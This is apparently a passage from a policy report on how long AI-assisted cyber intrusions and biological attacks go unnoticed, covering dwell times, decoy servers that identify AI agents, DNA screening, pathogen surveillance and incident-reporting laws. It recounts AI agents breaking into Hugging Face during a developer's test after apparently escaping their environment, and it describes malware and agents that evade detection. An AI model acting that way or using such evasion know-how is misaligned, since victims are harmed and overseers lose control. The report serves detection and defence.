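Long intrusions are also hard to date. Organizations commonly delete computer logs after 90 days. If staff discover an intruder on day 122 of an intrusion, the record of the first entry is already gone, and investigators may have to estimate the starting date. A government that collects dwell times should publish separate figures for ransomware, data theft and espionage, and state how many of the starting dates are estimates.

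### Has AI changed the delay?

Mandiant did not consider breaches in 2025 to be "the direct result of AI". It attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, although attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software. This judgement was about how intruders got in, and AI could still have made them faster once inside.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has sped up attacks. Microsoft (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes attack timelines as shrinking. According to Coker, Microsoft found that AI had cut the time attackers need to find passwords, move between machines and steal data from days to minutes, but that none of the methods were new. Microsoft also saw attackers beginning to move to fully autonomous attacks and cited the JadePuffer campaign, which researchers identified in July 2026, as an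 example. These findings fit Anthropic's case of an intruder who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The security company Sophos is less impressed, concluding in *Nowhere, man* (2026) that the excitement about AI did not bring "a sea change for practical defense". Both companies may be right. If attackers use the same methods faster, defenders need the same protections as before but have less time to react.

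Mandiant's figures stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot show how this year's models have affected dwell time. A lower figure for 2026 would not necessarily be an improvement, because an AI agent that steals data and delivers a ransom note within a day produces a dwell time of one day but leaves the victim almost no chance to intervene. In espionage, an agent could lengthen dwell time by working slowly and imitating normal activity, or shorten it by attacking so many organisations that one of them notices.

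### Can anyone tell that AI was used?

Egan and Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, wrote in February 2026 that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers had used its service.

Even an ordinary cause can take a long time to find. When Australia's first online census crashed within hours in 2016, officials and the public suspected foreign spies. Investigators took months to establish that an amateur attack had brought down a badly prepared system. Egan and Nie want a review board that would investigate AI's part in serious incidents.

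Some malware leaves direct evidence. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, but PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, two programs that Mandiant lists, query a language model while running, which helps them evade detection. If the model is hosted elsewhere, each query has to leave the victim's network. A hospital database server that suddenly contacts an AI service is suspicious because it normally has no need to. A third program, QUIETVAULT, looks for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and uses them to search for passwords and access keys, so its queries are much harder to distinguish from an employee's.

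Legitimate AI use produces many signs similar to those of an attack. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to corporate security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% were genuine security risks. If that share held in June, a team that had 100 such alerts in February would have had 785 in June, about 46 of them genuine. Genuine risks would include employees' careless use of AI tools as well as attacks.

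Someone who sees more of the network could watch traffic to AI services. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. That is a different problem from misuse, but many of the traces are the same. The researchers judged that the most reliable place to detect such systems is in traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, and rated the feasibility of doing so as medium. They had no confirmed incident to test this on. They also warned that outsiders see less as people move models from the cloud onto their own machines.

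This method has a further gap when used to detect misuse. In an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign, the attacker's computer exchanges messages with the AI service and then sends commands to the victim. The victim sees the commands but not the traffic with the AI service. An internet provider might see the attacker connect to that service, but so do millions of its other customers every day.

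Speed is also a weak sign that an attacker used a language model. Bollinger and colleagues gave round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace a low detection value because it is easy to imitate. Ordinary attack programs have worked faster than people for decades, so a burst of rapid commands suggests automation, but not necessarily a language model.

### Decoys that recognise AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to look valuable and poorly protected. Honest users have no reason to log in, so its owner can assume that visitors are attackers and only has to work out which are AI agents rather than people or simpler programs.

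Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for AI agents among attackers by placing messages to them on decoy servers. A simple attack program ignores such a message, but a language model may follow its instructions. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read the message and type a reply. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents.

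That is roughly one potential agent per million attempts, not per million attackers, because a single program can make thousands of attempts. Some of the eight may have been people. In one session, the attacker followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which is more typical of a person. The decoys could not detect anyone who had used a chatbot only to prepare an attack. The trial ended by January 2025, before the first large campaigns run by AI agents, so its count is weak evidence of how common such agents are now.

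Newer models are better at rejecting hidden instructions, so the same decoys would probably miss more agents today. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that do not depend on such instructions. Each offers something an attacker wants, such as access keys, but first requires information from the visitor's software, which may be the name of the model it uses or a written explanation of a change to the system. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, and a classifier compares the text with samples from known models.

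The researchers define how well a demand g separates different attackers:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(B))]

A and B are two combinations of a model and the software that controls it, and g(A) and g(B) are the probability distributions of their answers. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if A and B never give the same answer. E is the average over all pairs. For example, if a demand allows only a yes or a no, and one model answers yes 90% of the time and another 20%, the distance between them is 0.7. A request to open a web page scores low because every agent does it in much the same way, while a request for a paragraph of text gives the models many chances to differ.

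Two of these decoys identified the right model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers identified in 92% of runs which of four control programs an agent was using. When they told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

These results come from tests in which the true model was always one of the candidates. When the classifier has only the text, it picks the closest match, so it would misidentify an open-weight model it had never seen. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified 97% of common decoys when its instructions listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% when they did not. And the models that attack decoys may differ from those that attack real targets such as hospitals.

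Outside such tests, identification can depend on luck. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks learned that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model only because the attacker had accidentally left session logs exposed.

### An intrusion with dates on both sides

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models during an internal test, so this was not misuse by a person. The case is still useful here because dates are known for both the victim and the developer.

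| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents' activity begins |
| 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 | The intrusion ends |
| By 16 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and reports it to law enforcement |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
| 18–19 | OpenAI employees begin to see signs that their agents were involved |
| 20 | The two companies speak for the first time |
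| 21 | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |

The attack began on 9 July according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but on 11 July according to a Hugging Face founder quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Both dates could be right if the agents first tried to leave OpenAI's test environment on 9 July and reached Hugging Face two days later.

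Hugging Face therefore took at most five days to notice, far less than Mandiant's median. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but said the model was unknown. The public learned the model's name five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts, and only because the developer supplied it. Hugging Face works with AI models every day, so most other victims would probably find it harder to recognise an AI agent.

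By these accounts, staff at OpenAI, the developer, first saw signs of the activity nine or ten days after it began, when Hugging Face, the victim, had already published its disclosure. Several of these dates come from Reuters, and OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. A country that relied only on reports from developers would have learned of this intrusion later than one that also took reports from victims.

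### What a national view adds

A government can place sensors where its agencies' networks meet the internet. These can sometimes detect what a victim's own software cannot, such as unusual traffic from a router infected with BRICKSTORM. However, they miss intruders moving between machines inside the network, cannot read most encrypted traffic and generally do not cover private hospitals or power companies. Sensors that look for known attacks also miss new ones. In 2020, the US government's EINSTEIN system did not detect intruders who had entered federal agencies through SolarWinds software updates. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign that December, months after it had begun.

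Governments can also pass indicators from one victim to others. An indicator is a sign of a particular attacker, such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Kutscher warns that fixed indicators are no longer enough, because attackers quickly change their addresses and write custom software. AI makes both easier. Descriptions of attackers' behaviour, such as using a stolen login token to copy thousands of records at once, stay useful for longer.

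Pooling reports helps most when one group attacks many organisations. Suppose it enters n organisations on the same day, and each has the same constant chance of noticing, independently of the others. If T is the median time for a single victim, the median time until the first of them notices is

T(n) = T / n

For espionage, T is 122 days. With 30 victims, about the number of organisations attacked in the campaign that Anthropic reported, the first would notice after about four days. If a warning then took two weeks to reach the other 29, they would learn of the intrusion around day 18, more than three months before a typical victim would notice on its own.

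Assuming that each victim's chance of noticing is independent is optimistic. If the intruders hide on the same kind of router everywhere and nobody monitors those routers, 30 victims are no more likely to notice than one. The first organisation to notice something also has to recognise what it has found and report it.

A pooled warning about fast crime usually comes too late for the first victims but can protect later ones. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report spread at least 14 break-ins over a month, so a warning after four days could have reached most of the victims before the attacker did.

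A 2022 US law requires organisations in the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report cyber incidents. Egan and Nie note that pooling these reports also lets officials look for patterns that no single victim can see. If the reports also included evidence of AI use, such as queries to an AI service or the times of the intruder's commands, officials could compare them with developers' records. The reports would provide the second list needed for a capture-recapture estimate, and the cases that match would provide the overlap. The comparison works only while victims and developers still have their logs. Half of the espionage cases in Mandiant's data lasted longer than 122 days, by which time a victim that keeps logs for 90 days has deleted the earliest ones.

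## How long would a biological attack go unnoticed?

A biological attack leaves fewer records than a network intrusion. Before the attack, a government may have little evidence beyond a few purchases and a colleague's suspicions. Afterwards, detection depends mainly on doctors, air filters and sewage samples.

### Orders for DNA

Biologists often synthesize DNA, or have it synthesized, instead of extracting it from living things. They print it on a benchtop machine in their own laboratory or send the sequence as text to a company that makes the molecule. Synthesis turns a design on a computer into physical material, so researchers consider it the key place to intercept misuse, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). A supplier can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2006, one supplier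 sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting.

Screening in the United States remained largely voluntary for the next two decades. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, May 2026) described guidance that encouraged suppliers to report suspicious orders to the FBI but did not require it, although they did have to report possible breaches of export controls. There was no clear definition of a suspicious order, so each company used its own. Suppliers had to establish that a customer had a legitimate need only if the order contained a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin. The person who placed the order was often buying for a whole laboratory.

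On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. The health and agriculture departments will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

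The policy also requires screening services to send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers to report concerns they cannot resolve. This could let officials see suspicious orders sooner. However, NIST has yet to set reporting deadlines, and the rules do not take full effect until October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, which account for an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers may screen every customer, but those without federally funded customers have little reason to pay for it. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Two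 bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and large US synthesis companies support such legislation. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Other countries are at different stages.

| Place | Screening rules | Duty to report suspicious orders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mandatory for federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 | Yes, for certified suppliers and screening services |
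| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; a law is under consideration | None under the guidance, which is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed law covering all suppliers, with adoption expected in 2027 | Yes, in the proposal |
| New Zealand | A bill that would make screening mandatory has stalled | Left to the regulator |
| China | No national policy, though some large suppliers follow an industry standard | None specific to screening |

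The British guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and update the information every 18 months (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that the government was considering a law that might make screening of customers and orders compulsory. The European proposal goes further by requiring sellers, including online marketplaces, to assess whether each buyer has a legitimate need, record every transaction, and refuse and report suspicious ones (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). Mehta and Hopkins put the maximum penalty at 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

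A country without its own rules may still benefit from other countries' rules. US buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a reason to meet American standards. But suppliers would report worrying orders to American authorities, and a deploying country would learn of them only if those authorities passed the reports on.

In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) give suppliers the job of detecting suspicious orders, refusing them and reporting them where appropriate, and leave governments to investigate whether anyone dangerous placed them. Most flagged orders will come from legitimate scientists, as most flagged AI conversations do, so the value of a report depends on how quickly an investigator can rule out an innocent explanation. Once a laboratory has sequenced the organism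 behind an outbreak, investigators could also search eight years of stored orders for a match.

### Equipment purchases and tips

Governments know much less about who buys laboratory equipment. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends a US federal licence for sensitive equipment, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase, a register of owners and tracking of resales. The register would let officials compare a worrying DNA order with the buyer's equipment. It would also cover many ordinary laboratories, since fermenters and centrifuges are used in brewing, medicine and teaching.

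Without a register, finding an illegal laboratory can depend on luck. In December 2022, a building inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with freezers of biological samples and nearly 1,000 mice. Mehta and Hopkins mention a more recent case in which federal agents found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas.

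Colleagues may notice more than purchase records can show, because someone who already works with an organism has no need to order its DNA. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although the suspect died in 2008 before any trial. Investigators cited door records showing that the scientist had worked unusual night hours in the laboratory shortly before each mailing. Those records existed in 2001, but nobody had a reason to read them until after the attack.

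### What an alert doctor can catch

The anthrax letters are the best-documented example of doctors detecting a biological attack.

| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Postmark on the first known letters |
| About 22 September | The first victim develops a skin infection |
| 2 October | A Florida hospital admits a photo editor, and a doctor suspects anthrax |
| 4 October | Laboratories confirm anthrax, and officials announce it |
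| 9 October | Postmark on letters to two US senators |
| 15 October | A senator's staff open one of them |
| 21 October | The main mail-sorting centre in Washington closes |

In the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, sixteen days passed between the first postmark and the first confirmed case. That patient, in Florida, had reached hospital only two days before confirmation, and a doctor there saw suspicious bacteria in his spinal fluid. Several people in New York and New Jersey already had skin anthrax, but their doctors had misdiagnosed it. After officials announced the Florida case, doctors knew what to look for and recognised the earlier ones.

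The second mailing shows that people can notice an attack quickly and still not know who is at risk. The senator's staff saw powder and raised the alarm at once, but the letter had passed through the sorting centre days earlier. Officials did not expect spores to escape from a sealed envelope, and the centre stayed open for six more days. Two of its workers died. In all, the letters infected 22 people and killed five.

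An attack using a common disease can go unrecognized for much longer than one using anthrax, which is rare enough that one confirmed case is an emergency. In autumn 1984, members of a religious group contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials noticed the outbreak within days but attributed it to poor hygiene among food handlers. About a year later, they learned it was deliberate, after the group's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

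Doctors add little to the cost of the surveillance system because they already see these patients. To detect an attack, they need training, a laboratory that can identify unusual organisms, and someone to report to. Doctors took about four days to detect the simulated anthrax attacks described earlier, but a new virus that causes fever and cough would be harder to detect. A standard test might only rule out influenza, and the doctor would then send the patient home.

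### BioWatch

Air sampling could detect a release before anyone falls ill. The US government started BioWatch in 2003 for this purpose and placed collectors in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Each collector draws air through a filter. Staff normally pick up the filter once a day, and a laboratory tests it for DNA from a short list of agents, including anthrax.

A result takes 12 to 36 hours from when the agent reaches a collector. If the agent arrives just after staff have changed the filter, almost 24 hours pass before anyone collects it, and transport and testing take up to another 12. Even after 36 hours, the result would come more than two days before the doctors in the simulations detected the attack. But the system can detect an agent only if it is on the list of agents tested for and the air reaching a collector contains enough of it.

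The system has raised many alarms without detecting an attack. In October 2003, filters in Houston tested positive for the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a disease that people can catch from rabbits and ticks. Officials looked for sick people and found none. GAO counted 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, about one a month, and none came from an attack or proved to be a threat to public health. The likely source in many cases was a harmless relative of the target organism, or the organism itself living naturally in the soil.

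The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, denied that these were false alarms. In 2012 its chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, wrote that laboratories had performed more than 7 million tests without a false positive. In this view, the tests were right because the DNA they reported really was on the filter, and health officials then had to decide whether it indicated an attack.

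Both sides can be right, because they are using different measures. Even if all 149 results count as errors, no more than about one test in 47,000 was wrong, a specificity above 99.99%. The positive predictive value for an attack was still zero, because no attack happened. A mayor deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether there has been an attack, and finding a natural bacterium is not enough to establish that. Local officials learned to wait for other evidence before acting, which adds to the delay BioWatch was meant to shorten.

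GAO's main criticism, in a 2015 audit, was that the department lacked reliable information about how small a release the system could detect. The department's tests had not reproduced the conditions in which collectors operate. GAO advised against upgrades until the department knew what the existing system could do. The department had already cancelled a more automated version in 2014, after an estimate put its lifetime cost at $5.8 billion. In 2021, GAO found that the next replacement, meant to raise an alarm much faster, also relied on unproven technology.

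Defenders of BioWatch have a better argument than the one about false positives, which is that it brought health departments, laboratories and police together to plan for an attack, and that no other system looks for an agent before people become sick. It costs about $80 million a year, which is small compared with the harm from a large anthrax release. However, nobody can say how much of that harm BioWatch would prevent until they know which releases it would miss.

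### Testing sewage for known pathogens

Sewage testing can detect infections in people who have no symptoms or never see a doctor, and one sample can cover a town. Laboratories look for the genetic material of particular organisms with PCR, which copies a chosen sequence until there is enough to measure. For COVID-19, these tests generally become reliable when tens of people per 100,000 are infected, although the limit varies with the sewers, the weather and the laboratory. Results usually take several days.

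In 2022, sewage samples from a London treatment works serving about 4 million people contained poliovirus, although doctors had not seen a single case of paralysis. Well under 1% of infected people become paralysed, so hundreds could have been infected before a patient appeared. The first of these samples dated from February, but officials did not announce the finding until June. British laboratories find an isolated vaccine-derived poliovirus in sewage one to three times in a normal year, so it took a series of related viruses to show that this one was spreading.

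Sewage testing can miss a deliberate attack because it detects only the organisms the laboratory tests for, and only if infected people excrete them. Someone who has inhaled anthrax spores may excrete few or no bacteria, whereas intestinal infections are much easier to detect.

### Sequencing everything in the sample

Metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens without a list of which ones to look for. A machine reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software searches them for anything dangerous, unfamiliar or growing from week to week. This is difficult with sewage, which contains so many bacteria and viruses that infect bacteria that only a tiny share of the fragments come from viruses that infect people.

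A simple model shows how many people must be infected first. Let b be the share of reads that come from the new pathogen in a week when 1% of the population becomes infected. If the laboratory produces n reads a week and needs K reads from the pathogen to recognise it, the share of the population infected by then is

C = 0.01K / (nb)

The speed of the epidemic drops out of this formula, because the total number of reads from the pathogen depends on how many people have been infected in all. Speed matters during the wait for results. If results take d days and infections double every D days, the share infected grows to

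C × 2^(d/D)

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm et al., 2025) estimates b by comparing sewage data with infection rates. The estimates vary by orders of magnitude between viruses and between laboratories' methods. For the virus that causes COVID-19, about one read in 10 million is realistic in favourable samples. If a laboratory produces a billion reads a week and needs 100 from the pathogen, C is 1%, or 10,000 people in a city of a million. If results take a week and infections double every 3.5 days, 40,000 people will have been infected before anyone sees the result.

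The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Software that needs only ten reads to detect a virus would bring C down to 0.1%, while a virus that leaves a tenth as many traces in sewage would raise it to 10%. Sequencing ten times as many reads would offset the weaker signal but cost ten times as much. A billion reads cost very roughly $1,000 to $2,000, so sequencing that many each week at one site would cost $50,000 to $100,000 a year, excluding staff and transport.

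Sequencing samples from sick people finds a new pathogen much earlier, because a swab from an infected patient contains far more of it. Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Net*, modelled a network of US emergency departments that would sequence samples from patients with respiratory symptoms. If c is the share of such patients that the network covers and s the chance that sequencing finds the pathogen in an infected patient, the probability of finding it among the first v infected patients to arrive is

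P = 1 − (1 − cs)^v

If surveillance covers 30% of patients and has a 90% chance of detecting the pathogen in each patient it covers, the chance of detecting it in at least one of ten patients is about 96%. The full simulation in *Threat Net* similarly found a 95% chance of detection after ten emergency visits and 79 infections nationwide. The surveillance would cost an estimated $400 million to $800 million a year.

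That figure assumes a disease like COVID-19, which sends a fair share of patients to hospital soon after infection. It also assumes that chance determines whether each patient goes to a hospital in the network, but after an attack on one city, the first ten patients might all go to hospitals outside the network. Sewage sequencing has an advantage for a pathogen that spreads for months before causing serious illness, because it does not depend on anyone feeling sick.

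### Comparing the routes

| Route | What it can detect | Infections before detection | Delay from sample to result | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert doctor | Diseases with distinctive signs or a routine test | As few as one | Hours to days | Little beyond normal care |
| Air sampling (BioWatch) | A short list of agents that reach a collector | None | 12–36 hours, including time on the filter | $80 million a year |
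| Sewage testing by PCR | Listed pathogens that people excrete | Tens per 100,000 people | Several days | About $125 million a year for the US national programme |
| Sewage sequencing | Known and unknown pathogens that people excrete | 1% of the population in the example | Assumed to be a week | $50,000–100,000 a year per site for sequencing alone |
| Sequencing of emergency patients | Known and unknown pathogens in sick people | 79 nationwide in the simulation | Hours to days | $400–800 million a year |

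All these routes detect the organism or the illness, so they work the same whether or not AI helped the attacker. AI might widen the range of organisms attackers could make, which would strengthen the case for methods that don't rely on a list of known organisms. Investigators can look for AI's role later, for example by comparing the organism with the biology cases that developers have found in their records.

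Whether the organism spreads from person to person matters much more. Inhaled anthrax normally doesn't, so the number of people infected is fixed soon after the release. Late detection can still lead to deaths among them, because treatment works best early, but it leads to few new cases. If the release infects 0.1% of a city, a system that can detect an attack only once 1% are infected will never detect it. Doctors and air sampling are therefore the most likely means of detection.

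With a contagious disease, delay multiplies the number of victims. If 100 people are infected at the start and the number doubles every 3.5 days, 25,600 people will be infected after four weeks. The sewage laboratory in the example would have enough reads after about 23 days, when 10,000 of the city's million people had been infected, and would get the result a week later. A hospital network that included the city could find the pathogen soon after the first patients arrived, perhaps two or three weeks before the sewage laboratory did. No likely improvement in the laboratory's speed would save as much time.

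### How long natural outbreaks go unnoticed

The same doctors and laboratories that detect natural outbreaks would have to detect a deliberate attack. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, Chan and colleagues (2010) found that, for outbreaks verified by the World Health Organization, the median time from start to discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009. These figures exclude outbreaks that ended before anyone noticed them, just as dwell times for computer intrusions exclude intrusions that were never detected.

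Official reporting can take much longer than a doctor's telephone call. In the United States, the median delay from a patient's first symptoms to a national report ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough, according to *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases* (2004). For several intestinal infections, including salmonella, fewer than 40% of reports arrived within one incubation period, which is long enough for people infected by the first patients to become ill. Electronic records have since sped up reporting, so these delays are probably shorter today.

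Under a more recent standard, the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authorities within one more day, and complete the first response measures within another seven. Bochner and colleagues applied this target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda (*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries*, 2023).

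| Step | Target | Events that met it | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 54% | 6 days |
| Notification | 1 day | 71% | Less than 1 day |
| Early response | 7 days | 49% | 8 days |
| All three | | 27% | |

The slowest event took 157 days to detect, although the median detection time looks good. Of all events, 27% met all three targets, compared with about 19% if success at one step had no bearing on the others. This suggests that some health services tend to do well at every step, or that some kinds of disease tend to be easier to handle throughout. Health officials reconstructed the dates afterwards and often had to guess when an outbreak started.

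A response that met the target could still come late for a fast-spreading disease. In the example above, infections double twice in seven days and more than four times in the full 15 days, enough for 100 infections to become nearly 2,000.

### National programmes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has the widest range of systems, but their funding is insecure. Its national programme samples sewage at well over 1,000 sites, which serve roughly two fifths of the population. The administration's 2026 budget request would cut the programme's funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. A separate federal programme tests volunteers arriving at airports and waste water from aircraft. This testing can find a new variant before it spreads within the country.

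The Belfer Center report calls US outbreak detection "too reactive" because health services often identify a threat after it has begun to spread. It recommends funding sewage and air monitoring nationwide, including in rural areas, and building a single system to combine the results with data on emergency visits, genetic sequences and patient records. Combining them would help most when the signal in each source is too weak to justify an alarm by itself.

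The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has announced a pilot programme, mSCAPE, that uses metagenomic data to watch for infectious diseases that could threaten the country. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) sets out a new national approach to biological surveillance, which Britain adopted in July 2026.

In October 2026 the British government announced an independent AI Biosecurity Lab, with earlier detection of biological threats as one of its two initial aims. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the backing at up to £300 million, of which only £100 million is government money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The credits can pay for analysis but not for collecting or sequencing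 samples. The announced contributions do not include the companies' records of biological misuse, which might give a warning before a biological agent is released.

The European Union has instead acted through water law. A directive in force since January 2025 requires member states to coordinate their health and sewage authorities and decide which pathogens to monitor. They have until mid-2027 to write it into national law, so coverage will vary for some time. A country that can't afford a sewage network or routine sequencing could start by paying a few laboratories to sequence samples from severely ill hospital patients whose tests have found no cause.

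## What must be reported, and why do those who know hold back?

When a developer or an attacked organisation notices something, the government learns of it only if they report it or someone else finds out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes reports of harm as a way to monitor the effects of AI models after deployment.

Several governments now have reporting laws. Most of the duties they place on AI developers begin only after serious harm, and none requires a developer to report a mere suspicion about a user.

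### The rules in December 2026

Four of the six sets of rules below apply to AI developers. The other two, CIRCIA and NIS2, apply to organisations that suffer a cyberattack.

| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
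| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | None of its own | Yes, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Since January 2026 |
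| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, police or a public safety agency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA (US) | Larger or especially important organisations in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | No fixed fine; subpoena and court action | No; final rule pending |
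| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report within a further month | National cyber authority or response team | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations | Yes, through national laws |

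Developers that sign the EU code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is actual harm from a "catastrophic risk". The thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same as those Casper used for a "major" terrorism incident. The second is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The other two, unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. Developers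 may report incidents involving models trained with less computing power than frontier models, but do not have to. By January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes the 72-hour deadline as the main way New York's incident rules differ from California's. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not yet concluded that one has. The new office can add further reporting requirements by regulation. The Trump administration would prefer a single federal law over separate state laws, so neither state's rules are certain to last.

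In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require certain critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the move away from voluntary reporting stemmed from concerns after the SolarWinds intrusion and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and the rule had been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can do so voluntarily,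 on a form that since November has used the terms of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to describe attacks.

Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that one incident at an electricity or water company can already require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new CIRCIA rule to existing ones (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

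### When the clock starts

All these deadlines start when an organisation discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. They therefore do not limit how long an incident goes undetected before then, which was a median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases.

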